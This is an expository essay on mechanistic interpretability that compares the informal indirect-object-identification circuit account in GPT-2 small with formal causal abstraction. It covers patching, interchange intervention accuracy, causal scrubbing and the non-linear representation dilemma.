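# What formal causal abstraction adds to informal circuit accounts of neural networks

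## Circuit accounts and how they are usually tested

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, meaning the numbers the network produces between input and output and the learned weights behind them. This work often produces a circuit account, in which a researcher picks a behaviour, finds a small set of components that seems to produce it, and describes in words what each one does. Since the early 2020s, some researchers have wanted the explanation to be an explicit causal model whose variables correspond to particular places in the network, so that anyone can intervene on both the model and the network and compare the results. This approach is called causal abstraction. How much it adds depends on how good the informal accounts already are. One of the most studied informal accounts concerns a small grammatical task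 in the language model GPT-2 small.

### Transformers and circuits

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stream at any layer therefore equals the initial encoding plus everything that earlier components have added, so it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to be predicted next.

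Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one. The match between query and key determines how much weight each position gets, and the head "attends to" the positions with large weights. It adds a transformed copy of the information there (the "value") to the stream at the current position. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. The notation 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

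A graph can represent a network's whole computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph, together with the claim that its nodes and edges produce a given behaviour.

### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

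They measure performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, averaged over many sentences. For GPT-2 small, the average is 3.56. On a sentence with exactly that difference, the model makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this measure because a component that only makes names more likely raises both logits and so doesn't change the difference. They also warn that the difference can rise when an intervention lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's.

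Wang and colleagues propose that the model identifies all the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute this algorithm to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they group into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position |
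| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after the first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, and so supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
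| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The circuit's main path runs from early layers to late ones. At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads mark that this token occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads carry that information to the end of the sentence and add it to the queries of the name movers. This greatly reduces the name movers' attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name.

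### Patching and ablation

The evidence for circuit accounts comes mainly from interventions. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual, and the researcher measures how the output changes. The choice of prompts matters because a patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to which person is named, but misses any component that responds only to the fact that the answer should be a country, however important it is.

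The direction of the patch determines what the test shows. Copying an activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the component was necessary there, because performance drops if it was. Copying from the normal run into the corrupted one tests whether the component was sufficient, because performance recovers if it was. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, though restoring either brings the behaviour back. If both heads are needed, corrupting one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not recover it.

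Ablation replaces a component's activation to remove the information it carries. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, which Wang and colleagues found noisy, perhaps because later components rely on its usual average value. They used mean ablation, which substitutes an average activation. They averaged over sentences from the same template but with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would still indicate that some name is repeated, which helps with the task. Resampling ablation substitutes the component's activation on one other input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this has the advantage of giving the component only values that the network really produces.

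Ordinary patching of a head affects everything downstream, so it cannot separate the head's direct influence on a target from influence that passes through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. They changed one head's output to its value on the three-name sentence, froze all the other heads at their original values, and recorded the input that the target component would then receive. In a final run, they changed only that input and measured the logit difference.

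They worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits caused large drops for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and large increases for 10.7 and 11.10. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads, and continued in the same way back to the previous token heads.

After locating a group of heads, Wang and colleagues ran further experiments to find out what it did. For the name movers, they passed a name through the head's own weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads were harder to test because they might transmit which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which only one of these signals had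 changed. Inverting the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and inverting the name signal lowered it to 1.77, so both signals were present and position had the larger effect. The logit difference is approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is 1 when original and −1 when inverted, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline.

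### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* also set out three criteria for the circuit as a whole. F(M) is the logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the logit difference when every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit is usually said to achieve 87% of the model's logit difference. The interventions covered only attention heads and left all the MLPs running. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 87% therefore depends on the MLPs as well as the circuit's 26 heads, and the account does not describe what the MLPs do.

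Papers also define faithfulness differently. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often define it ad hoc. They use the ratio (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), where ∅ is the model with everything ablated. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models make bracket-matching errors, uses only the logit of the correct token and replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted run. A circuit that scores 87% under one of these definitions may score differently under the other.

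An incomplete circuit can also score high on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, and found it about as faithful as the full circuit of 26. This can happen when a model has redundant parts. If it runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and either is enough for the task, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect score but have only half the mechanism. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy, since knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

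Completeness is meant to catch such cases. For any subset K of the circuit's heads, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model should leave similar performance, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the authors sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, and on these the full circuit clearly beat the naive one. But a greedy search, which built up K head by head to make the gap as large as possible, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The naive circuit did about equally badly. The offending subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the authors could not say what they had in common. This seems to me<br>

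the most serious evidence against the circuit in the original paper, and the 87% gives no hint of it.

The minimality test, by contrast, checks whether the circuit contains heads it does not need. A head passes if, once some suitable set of other heads has been removed, it changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. All 26 heads pass, but this threshold is low. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 pass by changing the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 after all the name movers and negative heads have been removed.

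### Locating components and explaining them

Together, these tests are good evidence that the 26 heads matter and perform much of the computation on sentences of this type. They are much weaker evidence about what each head computes. Calculating F(C) requires only a list of heads and token positions, so the circuit would still score 87% if a researcher swapped the descriptions of the duplicate token heads and the S-inhibition heads, or replaced the three-step algorithm with a different one. The completeness and minimality tests don't depend on these descriptions either, except that researchers can use the head classes to choose which subsets to try.

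Support for the descriptions has to come from the experiments on individual groups of heads, and the strength of that evidence varies. It is strong for the name movers. For the duplicate token heads, it consists largely of attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues list checks they did not have time to do, such as whether the heads' weights detect matching tokens. They also did not investigate how the induction heads produce a position signal, which differs from the function earlier work had attributed to such heads.

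The prose description of the algorithm is also imprecise in places. The first step is to identify all previous names, but the heads that supposedly do this detect repeated tokens, including random ones. The second step, removing the repeated name, could mean avoiding either the name itself or its position. These two mechanisms would produce different outputs when a name moves, and only the patching experiment on the two signals showed that the model uses both.

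Still, the verbal account led to a risky prediction. If the model works by finding the name that occurs only once, a second "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" in the same place, the rate was 0.4%. This result supports the algorithm as a description of behaviour. It gives weaker support to the assignment of steps to heads, because the prediction follows from the three steps alone, and Wang and colleagues grant that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

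Current work still leaves a gap between locating a circuit and explaining it. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers studying a capability count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a dataset for that capability. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that software increasingly locates the circuits, while people still work out what the components do mostly by hand.

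Causal abstraction addresses the explaining half. It requires a high-level model, which is a small causal model with named variables and rules that states the algorithm the network supposedly runs. For part of the IOI account, Mueller and colleagues wrote one with a variable for the subject's position, a variable for its identity, and a rule that computes the logit difference from the two. The researcher must then say which part of the network represents each variable, and the model predicts how changing that part should affect the output. A wrong description of the algorithm can then fail a test that a list of heads would pass. However, the experiment on the two signals already did much of this with ordinary patching and a fitted sum, and researchers must still think of the variables before they can run any formal test. This leaves the question of whether writing a circuit account as a causal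 model changes what researchers know about a network, or which circuit claims they believe.

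## What a circuit account must specify once it is written as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and rules for computing each variable from the others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats a neural network as a causal model whose variables are activations and whose rules come from the weights. The algorithm a researcher attributes to the network is another causal model, with far fewer variables. Intervening on either model means fixing a variable at a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation proceed, as in activation patching. The statement that the network runs the algorithm then becomes a claim about how the two models respond to interventions.

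### The commuting condition

The account must specify an alignment between the causal model and the network. The researcher assigns each high-level variable a group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and defines a function that maps those activations to the variable's values. For example, the function might map one pattern across four neurons to True and another to False. The account leaves out activations that belong to no group.

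Let L be the network and H the high-level model. Solve(L, i) stands for the values that all the network's variables take under an intervention i. The function τ translates those values into high-level ones, and ω translates the intervention itself. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that the claim covers,

τ(Solve(L, i)) = Solve(H, ω(i))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, then runs the high-level model with it. "Commutes" means that both orders give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues credit Beckers and Halpern (2019) with explicitly introducing constructive abstraction for probabilistic causal models. Researchers who study neural networks usually call it causal abstraction.

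An abstraction can discard a lot and still satisfy the condition. In one of the paper's examples, a tiny network outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1 and x1 + x2, with negative results set to zero, and its output is half their sum. For 5 and 3, the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The simplification drops the third neuron, merges the other two into one variable, and merges that variable's values into a single bit, which is 1 if x1 is at least as large as x2 and 0 otherwise. The resulting high-level model outputs x1 if the bit is 1 and x2 if it is 0. Every alignment breaks down into the same operations of dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

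An author who claims that this relation holds must specify the variables, their values, the rules and the alignment. The author must also state which interventions and inputs the claim covers, because "for every intervention" has no content until the interventions are specified. Since a trained network is unlikely to match the causal model exactly, the claim also needs a measure of error and a limit on how much error is acceptable. An informal circuit account can leave any of these unstated.

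### Two models of the same function

The hierarchical equality task shows why the extra detail is useful. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the correct output is (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The output is therefore True for (a, a, b, b) and (a, b, c, d), and False for (a, a, b, c).

Two causal models can compute whether the truth value of x1 = x2 matches that of x3 = x4. An equality model stores whether x1 = x2 in a variable, then compares it with whether x3 = x4. A copy model stores a copy of x1 and does all the comparing in the final step. Both give the same output on every input, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

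An interchange intervention can distinguish the equality model from the copy model. The researcher runs the model on a source input, records the value of the stored variable, and then runs the model on a base input with the variable fixed at that value. Suppose the base is (a, a, b, b) and the source is (a, c, d, d). In the equality model, the source sets the variable to False. The base's second pair matches, so the final comparison is between False and True, and the output is False. In the copy model, the source sets the variable to a, which is the value it already had, so the output stays True. If the source is (c, c, d, d) instead, the equality model still outputs True, while the copy model compares c with a and outputs False.

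The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, at the place that supposedly holds the variable, and observes the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) tested rival models of this kind on a trained network, including a model with both equalities, one with only the left equality, and one that stores the first object's identity.

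As an exact case, Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that solves the task with three shapes as the objects. In the first hidden layer, four neurons represent whether x1 = x2, and the other four represent whether x3 = x4. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both from different sources. Their code confirms that the commuting condition holds for all of them.

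The translations for the hidden neurons did not need to be written out, because a rule determines them. Each pattern of activations that occurs on some input gets the value that the high-level variable has on that input. This rule can refute a hypothesis before anyone swaps activations. If the same pattern occurs on two inputs for which the variable should differ, no translation exists and the abstraction fails. Patterns that no input produces also have no translation, so the hypothesis makes no prediction about them.

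### Interchange intervention accuracy and its chance level

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Neurons that have nothing to do with a variable can still have an IIA that looks high. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly, and a researcher tests the equality model on neurons that have no influence on the output. Each swap leaves the network's answer to the base unchanged. The equality model predicts a different answer only when the base and the source disagree about whether x1 = x2. If half of all inputs have a matching first pair, and the researcher draws base and source independently, they disagree half the time, so the irrelevant neurons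 score 50%.

Neurons that carry the network's final answer can also score 50%. Swapping them makes the network give the source's answer, which matches the equality model's prediction when x3 = x4 has the same truth value in the base and the source. This again happens in half of balanced pairs.

Irrelevant neurons score higher when the base-source pairs aren't balanced. If the researcher picks each object's shape at random from three options, the first two objects match in only a third of inputs, and the irrelevant neurons score 56%. With 100 options they score 98%, because the first two objects differ in almost every base and source, so the equality model almost never predicts a change. An IIA of 90% could therefore be strong evidence or lower than irrelevant neurons would score, depending on how the researcher chose the base-source pairs. On balanced pairs, 75% is halfway between chance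 and a perfect score.

### The indirect object identification account as a causal model

Wang and colleagues describe IOI in three steps: identify the names, remove the repeated one, and output the remaining name. Writing these steps as a causal model requires settling several details that they don't specify.

| Item | What the author has to choose |
|---|---|
| Variables | The repeated name, its position, or both |
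| Values | For position, the exact place in the sentence, or only whether the name came first or second |
| Rules | What to output if no name remains, or more than one |
| Alignment | The whole output of the four S-inhibition heads, or some part of it |
| Interventions | Swapping one variable at a time, or several from different sentences |
| Inputs | The 15 original templates, or also sentences with extra names |
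| Tolerated error | How far the predicted logit difference may be from the measured one |

The choice of variable changes the predictions. Suppose the base is "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source is the same sentence with "John and Mary" at the start. John is the repeated name in both, but he is the second name mentioned in the base and the first in the source. If the variable stores the name to avoid, replacing its value in the base with its value from the source changes nothing, and the answer is still "Mary". If it stores the position to avoid, the same replacement makes later components avoid the first name in the base, and the answer becomes "John".

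Wang and colleagues' patching experiment had already shown that the network uses both the position signal and the name signal. An account written as a causal model must also specify what to compare. If the test checks only which of the two names has the higher logit on average, a model containing only the position signal passes for every combination of the two signals, because position outweighs name in the fitted sum. A test of the size of the logit difference, which Mueller and colleagues' high-level model predicts, would reject the same model because it omits the name signal.

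The three steps also give no answer when both names occur twice, since removing every repeated name leaves nothing to output. An author can overlook this case in prose, but a causal model needs a rule for it, and the data make that rule hard to write. GPT-2 small's error rate with a second "Mary" was 23%. Picking at random between the two names would predict an error rate of about 50%, while removing only the most recently repeated name would predict almost no errors. A better model would probably have to weight each repetition, and the original description doesn't specify the weights.

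### Three procedures for testing a hypothesis

In an Alignment Forum post, Erik Jenner and colleagues compare three ways of testing whether a high-level model is correct. All three take a network, a high-level model and a correspondence between their parts, but they differ in which interventions the researcher makes and where the researcher looks for the effects.

**Interchange interventions** are the procedure behind IIA. The researcher chooses one or more high-level variables, draws a base and a source input for each, swaps the values in both the network and the high-level model, and compares the outputs. Using the same source in both guarantees that the interventions match, so the researcher doesn't have to specify how the network encodes a variable. However, the researcher can compare only final outputs, because comparing intermediate values would require an explicit translation between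 the two.

Early versions of the test allowed only one variable to be swapped at a time, so some bad hypotheses passed. Jenner and colleagues describe a network that runs several copies of one computation and outputs the majority result. Changing one copy never changes the majority, so a high-level model can give each copy a different, made-up role and still pass every test that swaps one variable. Current versions swap several variables at once.

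In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues intervene only on the network, using the high-level model to decide which activations should be interchangeable. The published version, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, presents a hypothesis as a statement of which activations a researcher can resample without affecting behaviour.

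In one of their examples, a network takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and component D checks whether either is true. A further component, C, supposedly doesn't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) agree that the first number exceeds 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one of them should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input at all. The full algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits:

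1. Draw a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each important component feeding into the current one, draw a new input on which the high-level model gives that component the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the unimportant components feeding into it, draw one random input and use their activations on that.
4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for its component, and repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start of the network.
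5. Compute the output from the assembled activations, average the network's performance over many such runs, and compare it with the original performance.

In the hierarchical equality task, scrubbing would never swap activations from (a, c, d, d) into (a, a, b, b), because the inputs differ on whether x1 = x2. It would instead use an input such as (c, c, d, a), where x1 = x2 also holds. This swap doesn't affect a network that stores the equality, but a network that stores a copy of x1 compares c with a and gets the answer wrong. Neurons with no influence on the output, which score 50% IIA, also fail under scrubbing, because the computation must be happening in components labeled unimportant in the hypothesis, and scrubbing replaces their activations with ones from random inputs.

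The algorithm also requires decisions that an informal hypothesis can avoid. If four activations supposedly don't matter, the experimenter must choose whether to draw their replacements from one random input, two, or four. According to the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, all three options are reasonable experiments, but each tests a slightly different hypothesis. Drawing each activation from a separate input permits more swaps and so tests a more specific claim.

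**Locally consistent abstractions.** Jenner's own proposal uses explicit translations and checks one step of the computation at a time. The researcher lets the network compute the next step from a component's input activations and translates the result, then translates the same input activations and lets the high-level model compute the step. The two results should agree at every step. For the equality model, this means checking that the translated value of the first four neurons is x1 = x2, and separately that the output follows from the two stored equalities. Researchers can learn the translations from data, though this raises the question of how flexible a translation may be.

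### Where the tests disagree

If a high-level model satisfies the full commuting condition, it also passes the interchange test and the local test. Jenner and colleagues think there are probably no other implications among the methods, though they did not write out a counterexample for every pair. Three of their cases show that each test accepts a high-level model that another rejects.

| Hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstractions |
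|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output is constant, and the high-level model contains invented steps before it | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Every high-level variable simply stores everything that reaches it | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The network averages two copies of a circuit, and the high-level model contains only one | Fail | Fail | Often pass |

The constant-output case also shows why an IIA of 100% does not establish an abstraction. In this example, the network's hidden neurons are always zero and its output is always True. The high-level model computes whether x1 = x2 and whether x3 = x4, but ignores both results and outputs True. The network and the model both output True under every interchange intervention, so IIA is 100%. But the network computes neither equality, and no translation can map neurons that are always zero to a variable that is sometimes True and sometimes False.

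Constant outputs are an extreme case, but the same thing can happen whenever a high-level model contains steps that don't affect the result. An earlier theorem from Geiger's group derives a valid abstraction from perfect IIA, but only for a high-level model reduced to a single intermediate variable. IIA measures only effects on the output, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) overstates the result when it describes a perfect score on all variables as showing that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models.

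The hypothesis that stores everything passes causal scrubbing because it makes two inputs interchangeable only if they are identical. It therefore permits no swaps, and the network's performance cannot fall. The duplicated circuit passes the local test because both copies hold the same value on any ordinary run. Their average therefore equals the value in the one copy that the hypothesis includes, and each step matches the hypothesis. An interchange intervention changes only that copy, so the average differs from the high-level model's prediction.

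Scrubbing can also be stricter than the other tests. It follows each path through the network separately, so a component on two paths can take two different activations in the same run. This mixes more inputs than swaps on the original network can and may expose failures that the other tests never trigger, but it takes more computing time.

Yet scrubbing compares average performance, so errors can cancel. In an example from the appendix, a network is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number. A right answer earns 2 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, while a wrong answer loses 1 point on easy questions and 20 on hard ones. "I don't know" always scores zero. A network that cannot unscramble numbers does best by guessing on easy questions and declining to answer hard ones. Under the false hypothesis that it outputs the correct answer on hard questions and its guess on easy ones,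 a hard question with the answer 1 is equivalent to an easy question on which the network guesses 1, so scrubbing swaps their activations. Half the hard questions then receive a correct answer, and the average score on them rises from 0 to 5. This false gain can hide a real loss elsewhere. The appendix concludes that causal scrubbing cannot work like a proof checker in mathematics, and that an efficient test that rejects every false explanation is probably impossible.

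These disagreements matter for the largest claim that Geiger and colleagues make, that causal abstraction unifies existing interpretability methods. Their list includes activation patching, path patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into more interpretable features) and steering (which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations). The claim is persuasive as a claim about vocabulary. They describe path patching, for instance, as nested interchange interventions. They place circuit analysis under ablation, which they describe as a test of a high-level model with three variables, two of which feed into the third. This is useful for reading the IOI paper, because three variables are too few to represent the separate jobs of duplicate token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers. Jenner and colleagues also find causal abstraction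 a promising common framework. But the methods still lack a shared standard of correctness, so a hypothesis can pass under one and fail under another.

### The missing pass mark

A single mismatch refutes a claim of exact causal abstraction. For trained networks, Geiger and colleagues offer a graded version, in which the researcher chooses a measure of similarity between high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic such as the average, and a cutoff η above which the high-level model counts as an approximate abstraction. They don't set a value for η or require a particular statistic. Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019 using the largest error over all interventions. A hypothesis that fails badly on one swap in a hundred would look excellent on average but poor by that standard.

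Readers can therefore disagree about whether an IIA of 85% confirms or refutes the hypothesis. The result can count against the hypothesis only if the author said beforehand which score would do so, on which inputs and with which swaps. Causal scrubbing has the same problem. Its usual score is 0% for a network whose outputs have been shuffled among the inputs and 100% for the original network, but it can fall outside that range, and *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the score is "not very meaningful as a fraction". Chan and colleagues do not guarantee that a hypothesis that passes is a good one.

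Requiring every explanation to pass a stricter test would not obviously help. Jenner and colleagues point out that acceptable explanations would be harder to find and might have to cover more of the network. The hope is that explanations that pass will hold up on unfamiliar inputs, but Jenner and colleagues consider this poorly understood.

Researchers can still compare two hypotheses without agreeing on a pass mark η. The equality model and the copy model make opposite predictions when the source (a, c, d, d) is swapped into the base (a, a, b, b). If the output is False on most swaps of this kind, the copy model is the worse account of that part of the network. The comparison covers only models that someone has written down, so a third model might predict the same swaps better than either.

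## Proofs that a passed test can still say little

To test the equality model against the copy model, a researcher must know which activations to swap. This was easy in the hand-built network because four particular neurons held each equality. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, and one neuron often contributes to several variables. Researchers therefore use a function called an alignment map to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, and look for the variable there.

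To intervene, the researcher uses the map to translate the activations for the base and source inputs into new coordinates, then copies the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable from the source into the base. The researcher then uses the map's inverse to turn the result back into ordinary activations and runs the rest of the network, so the map must be invertible. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, and gradient descent adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the high-level model's predictions.

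The definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on how complicated the alignment map may be, and a complicated map can make a circuit count as running an algorithm that it doesn't seem to run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches. But the two stored values agree exactly when the second pair matches, so an alignment map can turn "the stored values agree" into a coordinate. Swaps on that coordinate then have exactly the effects predicted by an algorithm that computes both equalities. Under the definition, the circuit therefore runs that algorithm, though it seems wrong to say so.

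### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved under five assumptions that the problem is general. Any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the same task, if the alignment map may be any invertible function of each layer's activations. The result covers the interventions researchers make in practice, which use only values the network produces on some input, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind.

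| Assumption | In plain words | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | True of text and of digital images |
| Injectivity | Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input | Proved, with probability 1, for transformers with random real-valued weights |
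| Surjectivity | At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it | Can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but seems to hold in practice |
| Matching order | The network has room to give each variable its own neuron, in the order the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for a small algorithm and a large network |
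| Correctness | The network gives the right answer on every input | Rarely exact: even GPT-2 small makes occasional mistakes on IOI |

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. It first gives every activation pattern that can arise a different number in each coordinate, which is possible because there are only countably many such patterns but uncountably many real numbers. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, and with it everything the network has received so far. The number in a coordinate therefore determines the value of any variable the researcher assigns to that coordinate.

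A swap combines a number from the source with numbers from the base. That combination doesn't occur without a swap, so the map can still send it to any activation pattern not already in use. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines what the high-level model would output after the swap. The map sends it to a pattern that makes the network give that output. Surjectivity guarantees that at least one such pattern exists, and there are uncountably many because a small enough change to the activations leaves the network's top choice the same. Each combination can therefore have its own pattern, which keeps the map invertible.

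In the earlier swap from (a, c, d, d) into (a, a, b, b), the equality model predicts False and the copy model predicts True. One map sends the mixture of base and source to activations that make the network output False, and another sends it to activations that make the network output True. Each hypothesis scores 100% with its own map, but in both cases the map computes the answer and the network only outputs it.

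With a rotation, a swap combines the source's activations along the chosen directions with the base's activations along all the others. Training can adjust the directions but can't set the resulting activations separately for each pair of inputs, so the proof fails for linear maps.

The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that gradient descent could find it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. If the maps that researchers train never behaved like this, the theorem would matter little in practice.

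### Untrained networks that pass

To find out, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and four numbers for each object. They compared three kinds of alignment map:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search picks the ones that hold each variable.
- The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space of activations. DAS originally used maps of this kind.
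- The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a neural network that can also run exactly backwards.

They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on 10,000 new ones. Each pair of objects matched half the time, so chance accuracy was about 50%.

With linear maps, IIA for the equality models fell substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the fall alone does not show where the network stores the two equalities. In networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most complex map reached more than 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

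The copy model's IIA, by contrast, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 interventions reached over 99% on those interventions, but with the full training set it didn't get above 55% even on the training data. The activations probably still contained the information about the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet was too small to represent the map the theorem describes. So IIA measured with a RevNet of this size can still distinguish the equality model from the copy model, but only because the RevNet's capacity is limited.

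The second set of experiments used the IOI task and Pythia language models, which have checkpoints saved throughout training. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave to") or ABBA ("A and B … B gave to"). The high-level model outputs B in the first case and A in the second. The interventions took place at the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

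Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a RevNet as the map, IIA was near perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower for the two small models after full training, perhaps because their activations point in similar directions late in training, which makes information harder to extract.

The checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model show how the result depends on the map. This model begins to solve IOI around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

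A network that fails the task cannot satisfy the commuting condition, because its answers differ from the algorithm's even without an intervention. Using the same input as both base and source would catch these cases and takes little compute. IIA then reduces to ordinary accuracy, because any invertible map, however complex, gives back the original activations. Randomly drawn pairs almost never contain the same input twice, so the IIA scores did not reflect this failure. The check does not help with networks that solve the task, which are the ones researchers usually want to explain.

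Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss non-linearly encoded variables if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow more flexible ones, they can't tell whether a high IIA comes from the network or the map. Causal abstraction doesn't specify how complex a map to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

### Linear maps, baselines and new inputs

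The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, that is, along particular directions or combinations of them. One reason to believe it is that later parts of a network can easily read information in this form. But a network could still encode some variables non-linearly, so the hypothesis is an empirical claim that the definition of causal abstraction neither includes nor implies.

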